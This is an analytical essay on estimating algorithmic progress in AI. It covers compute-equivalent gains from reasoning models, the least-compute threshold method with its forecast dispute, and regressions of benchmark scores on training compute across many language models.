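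One explanation is that developers can check mathematical answers automatically and therefore train for them more easily. Epoch AI thinks this probably explains part of the pattern, but there are exceptions. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a newer OpenAI model without reasoning training. The 10% figure may understate how often reasoning fails to help, because benchmark designers favour questions whose answers are easy to check.

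### Whether the pairs match

OpenAI does not disclose which base model it used for each reasoning model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's recent base models. Epoch AI called GPT-4o and o3 its most speculative pairing and thought OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead.

Newer evidence supports most of the pairings. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models with the same base should have the same loss. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, the loss is about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024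 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses.

These figures are consistent with GPT-4o being the base of o1, and they make GPT-4.5 an unlikely base for o3. They don't show whether o3 came from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, because the report gives no loss for GPT-4.1. Equal losses are only indirect evidence of a shared base, since two separately trained models could predict text equally well by chance.

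Models that share a base can differ in more than reasoning training. On a capability index that oaoage reports alongside the losses, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, the October update 133 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140. Neither 3.5 model was a reasoning model, so Anthropic gained three points by other means between June and October. If similar improvements continued into 3.7, they account for part of its seven-point lead over the October version.

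The amount of reasoning training also varies among the pairs. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that OpenAI described o3 as using ten times the training compute of o1, and interprets this figure as referring to reasoning training. The gains for o1 and o3 over GPT-4o therefore measure the effects of different amounts of reasoning training.

Some counterparts have already benefited from reasoning training. A developer can collect a reasoning model's correct solutions and train an ordinary model on them, a form of distillation. An earlier essay from Epoch AI suggests that the non-reasoning version of Grok-3, which did unusually well on a mathematics competition, may have been trained this way. DeepSeek trained V3, the counterpart of its reasoning model R1, partly on output from an earlier version of R1. Such a counterpart scores higher than it otherwise would, so comparing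 the pair understates the gain from reasoning training.

Even a counterpart without special training may reason in writing before it answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. They tested 36 models in three ways:

1. They asked the model to reason step by step.
2. They asked for the final answer alone, but let the model write as much as it liked.
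3. They wrote the opening of the answer themselves and, on most benchmarks, stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

Their strongest model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning raised its score by only 2.7 points over asking for an answer alone. However, the model still wrote long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for an answer alone. Compared with answers that the researchers cut short, reasoning added 16.0 points. At a slope of 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the illustrative value for MATH Level 5, those gains would correspond to CEGs of 1.4 and 8.7.

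Both comparisons are valid. The lower figure measures what an instruction to reason adds to the model as people would normally use it, and the higher one measures what written reasoning adds to an immediate answer. Changing the baseline can also reverse which of two models gains more. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues found this reversal in 11 of the 28 pairs among eight models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off.

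### What else the fitted curve contains

A family curve should show the effect of extra compute alone. But developers also improve their methods between releases, so a curve through successive releases is too steep, as is a line through models from different developers. Epoch AI acknowledged that this could lead it to underestimate the gain from reasoning.

If each tenfold increase in compute within a family came with better methods worth another factor of 3, an apparent tenfold step would be worth a factor of 30. Every logarithmic distance on the curve would then be too short by a factor of $\log_{10} 30$, or 1.48, and a measured CEG of 9 would really be $9^{1.48}$, or about 26. An opposite error could inflate the CEG, since a counterpart that benefited from recent improvements may sit above the curve, and its lead would then count towards the technique.

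The compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining once made up 90–99% of a model's training compute. Developers now also spend compute on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which the usual counts often leave out. If the counts omit more for newer models, the family's curve looks too steep.

Compute estimates for Claude may instead be too high. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to an addition to Mollick's article quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*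 (机器之心, 2026). If outsiders overestimate compute most for the newest models, the family's curve looks too shallow, which inflates the CEG. Overestimating only the counterpart's compute lowers the CEG, because that compute is the denominator.

Estimates of large gains also depend on the curve holding well beyond the models that define it. Davidson and colleagues give an extreme case with LATS, a program that lets a language model explore many possible lines of action. On HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several Wikipedia pages, LATS scored 39 points above a simpler method. The plain models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by 15 points and by an estimated factor of 10 in training compute. Extending the line through those two models gave a gain of $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. If the models had differed by 20 points, the estimated gain would have been about 90. Davidson and colleagues called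 the estimate very uncertain.

A sigmoid is more realistic than a straight line, but models at the lower end of a curve provide little information about its upper end. Epoch AI adds that a very large CEG may describe a model nobody could build. The world may not have enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's, and synthetic text would probably change how scores rise with compute.

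GPT-4.5 allows a partial check without the curve. Its lower loss shows that it was stronger than GPT-4o after pretraining, and OpenAI probably used more compute to train it. Yet o1 scored 142.5 on the capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5 and 127 for GPT-4o. By Davidson and colleagues' rule for pairs, o1's gain on that index exceeds the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's. OpenAI has not published either amount, so this lower bound cannot be calculated reliably. The result still supports a substantial gain from reasoning, but the index combines many tests, so it cannot confirm the estimate for any single benchmark.

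### Training compute and inference compute

A CEG counts only training compute, but many techniques also use more compute per answer. This was a problem even before reasoning models. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. With voting, Minerva's estimated gain rose from 1,700 to 1,200,000 on the MATH benchmark, but only from 5 to 6 on GSM8K. The MATH figures are implausibly large, but the contrast shows that extra inference can help far more on one benchmark than on another.

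The distinction matters for reasoning models because their training has been cheap and their answers are long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, while leading developers often spend tens of millions on pretraining. According to Epoch AI's August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplies the output of 3.7 by another 10 to 20.

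Epoch AI tried to separate the two contributions by using 3.7 without extended thinking as an intermediate step. It credited reasoning training with the gain from 3.5 to that version, and longer reasoning with the further gain from extended thinking. The contributions were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale, so a total CEG of 10 would be the product of two factors of about 3.2.

The problem with this split is that 3.7 writes longer answers than 3.5 even without extended thinking. Epoch AI mentioned the difference but did not correct for it. A later reanalysis of the same data corrected for it by plotting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its output length and extending the trend down to the length of 3.5's answers. The gap between the trend at that length and 3.5's actual score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

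| Benchmark | Points gained at equal output length | Further points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The correction is persuasive because it compares the two models at the same cost per answer, but it depends on a trend line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows that straight lines on such charts become S-curves over a wider range, so a line drawn through a few points may be wrong beyond them. Here, though, the line extends only from 3.7's shortest answers to answers half or a third as long. The reanalysis also found that training contributed less than longer reasoning whichever S-curve it used.

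These percentages are shares of points, so they cannot directly replace Epoch AI's shares of log-compute. A rough conversion assumes that the total CEG was 10 on GPQA Diamond and 40 on Mock AIME, which matches the fourfold difference Epoch AI reported, and that the baseline curves are straight over the relevant range. Training at equal length would then account for a factor of 2.4 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 on Mock AIME, and longer reasoning for 4.2 and 30. The larger gain on Mock AIME would come entirely from longer reasoning. Straight lines are a poor approximation for a 49-point rise, but the calculation suggests that benchmarks may differ mainly in how much long answers raise scores.

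No way of splitting the improvement between reasoning training and extra tokens is entirely satisfactory, because the two contributions depend on each other. Epoch AI notes that models such as the original GPT-4 improve little when users simply ask them to think for longer. Reasoning training makes the extra tokens useful, so one could credit it with the whole improvement, or only with the part that appears when both models use the same number of tokens.

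*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an experiment that steers a base model using a signal from a reasoning model about when to use each kind of reasoning step. The results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. If so, training and inference work together, and the percentage assigned to each is partly a matter of definition.

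### Pairs among 2026 models

More recent comparisons of paired models report scores or win rates without converting them to compute. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that reasoning versions usually had higher win rates than instruction-following versions of the same models, but in Mistral's Ministral family the reasoning versions did worse on almost all the datasets. On any benchmark where scores rise with compute, a lower score would mean a CEG below 1.

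Spatial tasks show a similar limit. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) found that reasoning versions of open models performed only slightly better than the ordinary versions. In the Qwen3-VL family, which handles images as well as text, longer reasoning was not associated with higher accuracy. When the reasoning mode failed on a question that the ordinary mode had answered correctly, its reasoning was 12% to 41% longer than average, depending on the model's size. A method that gave equal value to all reasoning tokens would miss this difference between spatial tasks and mathematics.

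Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around when reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, an index of coding tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting, which may explain the result. However, the index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

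Estimating CEGs will be harder for the newest leading models than it was for o1. Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers, which rules out the intermediate step that Epoch AI used for Claude. Open model families are more promising. The study of spatial tasks tested Qwen3-VL with and without reasoning at three sizes, the minimum number that Davidson and colleagues required before fitting a curve.

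## The least compute that reaches a given score

The sigmoid method needs a curve to convert scores into amounts of compute. Researchers can avoid the curve by fixing a score and recording how much training compute successive models used to reach it. This threshold method works for any model with a known score, release date and training compute. It therefore captures gains from data, fine-tuning, reasoning training and anything else that changed between releases. Its weakness is that a few unusual models can determine the estimate.

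### From a threshold to a yearly rate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a test and a score threshold.
2. List the models that score at least that much, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Go through the list by date and keep each model that used less compute than every earlier one. These models form the least-compute frontier.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

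If the line is $\log_{10} C = a - bt$, with $t$ in years, the annual efficiency factor is $g = 10^{b}$. If $b = 1$, the compute needed falls tenfold each year.

The method doesn't require a model family, and the old and new curves don't have to be parallel. But it assumes a constant rate of progress at each threshold, and it discards most of the data, because a model that reaches the threshold with slightly more compute than an earlier one has no effect on the line.

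Each model on the frontier uses less compute than the one before it, so the factor is always above 1, even if nothing has improved. Suppose the models that reach a threshold were released in random order of compute. The first model would always be on the frontier, the second would have a 1 in 2 chance of being on it, the third 1 in 3, and so on. A list of 22 models would contain 3.7 frontier models on average ($1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{22}$), and the line through them would slope downwards.

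Errors in the compute estimates also bias the minimum downward. If ten models were equally efficient but their estimates were typically off by a factor of two, the model with the lowest estimate would on average appear to need about a third of the true amount. Overestimates matter much less, because a model whose compute is overestimated joins the frontier only if it is among the first to reach the threshold.

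Short gaps between releases produce the most extreme results. If compute falls by a factor $r$ over $d$ days, the annual factor is $r^{365/d}$. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which implies an annual factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million.

### Thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the method to models from 2023 to 2025. The institute is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's training compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index was a plain average of ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), competition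 mathematics, and tests of coding and tool use.

MIRI set thresholds every five points from 5 to 65 and used only compute estimates that Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely". Only one model was on the frontier at 65 points, so MIRI could not fit a line there. The median slope across the other twelve thresholds corresponds to a factor of 16 a year. A mean with subjective weights corresponds to a factor of 57 a year, which MIRI rounds to 60 in the title.

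The table shows eight of the thresholds. MIRI calculated the last column by removing one frontier model at a time, recomputing the frontier and refitting the line.

| Threshold | Models reaching it | Frontier models | First and last frontier model | Annual factor | Annual factor with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16 | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70 | 1.2 to 10 million |
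| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6 | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210 | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17 | 14 to 26 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 16.5 | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February 2025 – September 2025 | 30,000 | 3,300 to 210,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 2.1 | – |

Two models can both score 45 on the index with quite different results on its ten tests, so these factors don't show how much the compute needed for any one test fell. The estimates for different thresholds range from 2.1 to 30,000, even though they all come from one index, one compute database and many of the same models. A similar spread between two separate benchmarks would therefore not prove that the benchmarks themselves caused it.

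Both extreme values are extrapolated from short periods. At 50 points, the frontier consists of two models released 36 days apart, and the second used about 7% less compute. A 10% error in either compute estimate would change the annual factor 2.6-fold. At 45 points, the fitted line falls about 330-fold in just under seven months, which converts to an annual factor of 30,000.

That frontier begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with far less. MIRI acknowledges that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week.

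At the low thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, the frontier begins with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 21.5, because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 8.3, but Epoch AI had no estimate of its compute. GPT-4 used much more compute than a score of 5 required, so the line probably starts too high and falls too steeply.

MIRI's result also depends on which average it uses. The 45-point threshold has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the mean slope. Without it, the weighted mean falls from 57 to 25. Removing the 25-point threshold as well lowers the mean to 17, close to the median. These two thresholds therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two headline figures.

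The median also changes with the data, from 13 with only the "confident" compute estimates to 70 with every available estimate, while the weighted mean stays between 47 and 57. An early version of the analysis gave about 200 a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. MIRI later corrected them.

These data still give good evidence of real progress. The frontiers for the nine thresholds from 5 to 45 have 53 places in total, compared with about 38 expected if the models were in random order. The size of the falls in compute is harder to establish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar method on Epoch AI's own capability index and found annual factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. The paper describes the method as unreliable and puts the results in an appendix.

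### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

The threshold method measures what MIRI calls catch-up progress, which is the rate at which the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone has first reached it. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods improve the most capable models, for a given growth in compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to reach the new level, and a list of released models doesn't show this directly.

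The two rates can differ considerably. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a gain of more than thirtyfold if BERT's own training is excluded. But DistilBERT's developers needed BERT first, and DistilBERT did not outperform it. Distillation therefore helps developers match existing models with less compute much more than it helps them surpass the best ones.

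Developers also work faster when they know that a capability is achievable, and they may learn how a competitor achieved it. But catch-up progress isn't necessarily faster than progress at the frontier. If extra compute brings diminishing returns for the largest models, better methods could matter more at the frontier than below it.

MIRI did not exclude distilled models or models trained on synthetic data. This is reasonable for estimating how soon other developers can match a capability, because they will be able to use existing models. But it makes the resulting factor a poor estimate of how quickly the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

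As a check, MIRI compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took $7.8 \times 10^{23}$, or 11 times less, and outscored the older model in its reasoning mode. At the weighted mean rate of 57 times a year, an 11-fold fall should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap.

The newer model generated about 60 million tokens on the index to do this, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. MIRI estimated that running the index would cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older, so the newer model cost less to train but about 11 times as much to test. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, though, since the two base models were also close in capability.

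### The dispute over outliers

A commenter on the analysis argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the results. Their developers, the commenter said, had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily reach the same scores with less. The commenter proposed separate estimates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

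The author replied by citing tests that remove one model at a time. Llama 3.1-405B was on only one frontier, at 25 points, and wasn't the most influential model there. Grok 3 had a larger effect at 45 points, but the annual factor was still about 3,300 without it. Rerunning the whole analysis without either model gave a weighted mean of 44 and left the median at 16.

The critic withdrew the claim but noted that a fall from 57 to 44 is sizeable when only two models change, and that probably only Grok 3 mattered. The critic also considered EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a very small model from the Korean company LG, important at 25 points. An unusually efficient late model can steepen a line as much as an inefficient early one.

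Missing models are harder to deal with. Many models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no usable compute estimate. The author cited o1, which would have reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute. If so, Grok 3 would not belong on the frontier and the slope would be gentler. The critic accepted this weakness but expected that missing models would usually make progress look slower than it was. Both can be right, since an efficient model missing from the start of a frontier makes the line too steep, and one missing from the end makes it too shallow.

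The rerun did not settle the complaint about the spread in the annual factors. They ranged from 1.15 to 19,400 with only the "confident" estimates, and adding the less certain ones, including one for Grok 4, gave a factor of $2.65 \times 10^{16}$ at 50 points. The critic thought the method was unreliable because its results were so sensitive to minor choices. The author agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence, but pointed out that most of the low values were still above the older estimate of 3 a year.

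The critic also gave reasons the factors might be too high. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer models more often use reasoning, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. After considering other evidence, the author estimated 20× a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

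### A forecast for September 2026

The exchange ended with two forecasts of the least training compute that any model would have needed to reach a score of 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. The analysis listed it with a score of 65.9 and $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute.

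| Forecast | Central estimate (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 20-fold |
| Critic | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | 13-fold |

By the deadline, a score of 65 was a much harder target than either forecaster had in mind, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. In January 2026 it replaced three of the ten, and the best scores fell from 73 to about 50, VentureBeat reported. More changes followed in September, and version 4.3 appeared three weeks before the deadline. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model that Alibaba released in April 2026, scored 43 on version 4.0, according to Doubleword's page about the model, but only 19 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis.

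A fairer test is whether a model trained with much less compute matched the DeepSeek model on the same version of the index. But the DeepSeek model's starting score of 65.9 is doubtful. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, which compiles data from Artificial Analysis, lists ten component scores for the model, which average about 57. The higher score may belong to DeepSeek V3.2, which Artificial Analysis dates to 1 December 2025, before MIRI last updated its data.

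Qwen3.6, which scored 43, appears to have passed both DeepSeek models. V3.2-Exp scored 32.9 on the later scale. V3.2 scored at most 42, because it was already available when version 4.0 came out and the best open model then scored 42.

Qwen3.6's training compute is less certain. Artificial Analysis lists the model as having about 36 billion parameters, of which it uses only 3 billion for each token. By the usual approximation, training took $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per token, so the critic's central forecast corresponds to about 17 trillion training tokens. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-30B-A3B also used about 3 billion parameters per token, and its training took $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If Qwen3.6 took the same amount, the compute needed had fallen about fivefold, which is within both 80% intervals but well short of both central forecasts. If Qwen3.6 was trained on twice as much text as the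 earlier model, the fall was only 2.4-fold, which is outside the critic's interval but inside the author's.

These figures are a lower bound on progress, because a model using less compute may have reached the same level before the deadline. The forecasters were probably right that required compute would fall several-fold in the year, but the evidence doesn't establish a fall of 13- or 20-fold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, also supports the general picture. Epoch AI gives a score of 144 to both DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen 3.5 Flash, a model with the same 35B-A3B design that Alibaba released in February 2026. If this model also took $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the compute needed to reach that score fell fivefold in about five months. That is a factor of nearly 50 when annualised, but only 5 when spread over the full year of the forecast.

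The tie on the index also hides differences between individual tests:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA (conceptual reasoning) | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| DTBench (conceptual reasoning) | 88% | 83% |
| Vending-Bench 2 (running a simulated business) | $1,034 | $463 |
| Text Arena, coding | 1,367 | 1,238 |

If the DeepSeek model's score is the threshold, Qwen 3.5 Flash would join the frontier on LMCA but not on the other three benchmarks. The same release can therefore count as a fivefold reduction in compute on one benchmark and as no evidence of a reduction on another.

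### Fixed scores on narrower tests

The closest example on a single benchmark is Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, which gave an annual factor of 2 to 5. A threshold at GPT-3's score would show no fall in compute between these models, because they used about the same amount for training and the method ignores how far a model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI therefore measured how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models and used that relation to convert gpt-oss-20b's lead into compute.

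This comparison still needs a curve, with its uncertainties, and uses only two models, but they are five years apart. Over that period, a tenfold error in the total gain changes the annual gain by a factor of only 1.6, whereas a 10% error had a larger effect at MIRI's 50-point threshold. The long interval makes the estimate of 2 to 5 more stable than most of MIRI's, although it averages over years before reasoning models existed and may understate recent progress.

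Another long comparison comes from nanochat, a small open-source model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, a 600-fold fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware more fully, and 8 from better data. Only the learning algorithms and data would reduce the number of operations, which gives a 40-fold saving in training compute, or a factor of 1.7 a year. The breakdown is a guess, but it shows why training cost can fall much more than training compute.

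Even on a single test, the estimated gain depends on the threshold score. In a study of image classifiers, Epoch AI warned that easy thresholds make better methods look unimportant, because early models can reach them with modest increases in compute. Early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach hard thresholds, so better methods appear to explain almost all of the progress. MIRI's factors don't rise steadily with the threshold, but each frontier has so few models that a real trend could easily be hidden.

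A long threshold series also needs a benchmark that stays useful for years. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because leading models had saturated it. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since introduced a Progress Index that tracks capability on one continuous scale, but its threshold charts cover cost, price and speed, not training compute. Developers publish prices far more often than training compute, so the price of a given score is easier to track. Researchers estimating training efficiency on a benchmark such as MMLU-Pro can get more from the limited data by fitting all the models at once, including those that never set a record.

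## Regressions on one benchmark across many developers

A regression on every model with known training compute estimates both how scores rise with compute and how much better newer models score at equal compute. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the logarithm of a compute-equivalent gain. The main difficulty is that models differ in many ways besides compute and date, and some of those differences affect the estimate.

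### From log-odds to a gain

For a model $i$ from developer $j$, released in period $t$ with score $s_i$ and training compute $C_i$, the equation is

$$\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score. The slope $\beta$ is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. The period effect $\delta_t$ is the average lead of models from period $t$ over models from a baseline period, and the developer effect $\nu_j$ is developer $j$'s average lead over a baseline group of developers. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ captures everything else that affects model $i$'s score.

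To find the gain for a period, suppose that a developer trains a model with compute $C_{\text{new}}$ in period $t$. The same developer would have needed $C_{\text{old}}$ in the baseline period to reach the same score. The developer effect appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves $\beta \log_{10} C_{\text{old}} = \beta \log_{10} C_{\text{new}} + \delta_t$, and so

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = 10^{\delta_t/\beta}$$

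If the equation uses the natural logarithm of compute, the gain is $\exp(\delta_t/\beta)$. The slope $\beta$ is then smaller by a factor of 2.3 than with the base-10 logarithm, so the gain is the same.

Converting scores to log-odds turns the S-shaped relation between score and compute into a straight line. With a slope of 0.79, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 20% to 36%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. A regression on percentage points would treat the last gain as much smaller than the others. The conversion works only if random guessing corresponds to a score of zero, so researchers first correct for guessing. On a test with ten options per question, a raw score of 23.5% becomes a normalised score of 15%.

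### An early version for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a model of this kind to more than 120 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Their equation makes accuracy the product of two sigmoids, one for compute and one for the number of training images, so a shortage of either can limit accuracy. Each sigmoid also shifts by a constant amount every year. By dividing the yearly shift by the compute coefficient, they estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, an annual efficiency factor of 2.5. The 95% interval for the halving time ran from 3.6 to 25 months, or annual factors from 10 down to 1.4.

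They wanted to estimate a separate effect for each year, but they had too few classifiers, especially from the early years. They therefore assumed a constant rate of progress and warned readers not to conclude that progress had been steady.

Regression was appealing partly because it needs no score threshold. The halving times that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated at fixed accuracies fell from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%.

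### 809 language models on MMLU-Pro

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, had enough data to estimate a separate effect for each period. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that the company Hugging Face ran. They divided the releases into three periods and estimated an effect for each of ten major developers. They put all other developers into three groups according to the average training compute of their models. They excluded reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute.

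In the fitted regression, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) have log-odds 0.692 higher than those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). The compute-equivalent gain from what Mertens and colleagues call shared algorithmic progress is therefore $10^{0.692/0.789}$, or 7.5.

This figure is uncertain because the slope has a standard error of 0.192. Moving the slope by one standard error in either direction, with the period effect unchanged, gives gains between 5 and 14. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to flatten the slope, which inflates the estimated gain.

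The 809 models also represent far fewer training runs. In the leaderboard data, 770 models derive from only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally assigned each derived model the compute of its base model, so any improvement a later developer made by fine-tuning appears in the results as better use of compute.

A gain of 7.5 from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last corresponds to an annual factor of about 3.5. The effect for the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024) is 0.702, which converts to a gain of 7.8, so all of the measured progress came between the first and middle periods.

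Zhang and colleagues, who used much of the same leaderboard, found a similar plateau. Their curves for earlier models still described later releases well on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. This confirmation is only partly independent because the two analyses share data, although one describes the average model and the other the top 2%.

### Progress or practice for the test

An experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, offers a possible explanation for the early jump. They ran a similar regression on 56 base models, with a single before-and-after effect starting in November 2023. They kept accuracy in percentage points and assumed it stays at chance up to some level of compute, then rises in a straight line. At equal compute, newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

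They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both benchmarks.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning only some of the older models on the practice material, which gave those models a lead similar to that of the newer models. Newer models showed no clear lead on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual form, but did once the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had therefore probably become better at answering questions in that format, and it is unlikely that they had simply memorised the answers to MMLU.

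The November 2023 cutoff is close to the boundary between Mertens and colleagues' first two periods, where all of their shared progress occurred. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the same problem affects MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. This problem may therefore account for much of the 7.5-fold gain, but nobody has rerun that regression after giving every model the same practice.

Such a gain would still be real in the narrow sense that an older recipe needs more compute to reach the score. But instead of training with 7.5 times the compute, the owner of an older model could train it on the multiple-choice material, which would take far less compute. That material amounts to about 30 million tokens, whereas developers pretrain their models on hundreds of billions or trillions.

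### Different samples, different gains

Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to 122 models from the major developers, and separately to the half of these models with less compute and the half with more. The last column below shows their reported coefficients for these samples, converted to gains as before.

| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Effect of the last period | CEG |
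|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

Among the major developers, the period effect is less than half as large and is not statistically significant. The 7.5-fold gain therefore depends mainly on the 687 models from other developers. The difference between the last two rows comes partly from the period effects and partly from the slopes. With a slope of 0.467, each unit of log-odds corresponds to more than twice as many powers of ten in compute as with a slope of 1.096. Sixty-one models are too few to show that large models gained 30 times more than small ones, but the result casts doubt on using a single slope for all model sizes.

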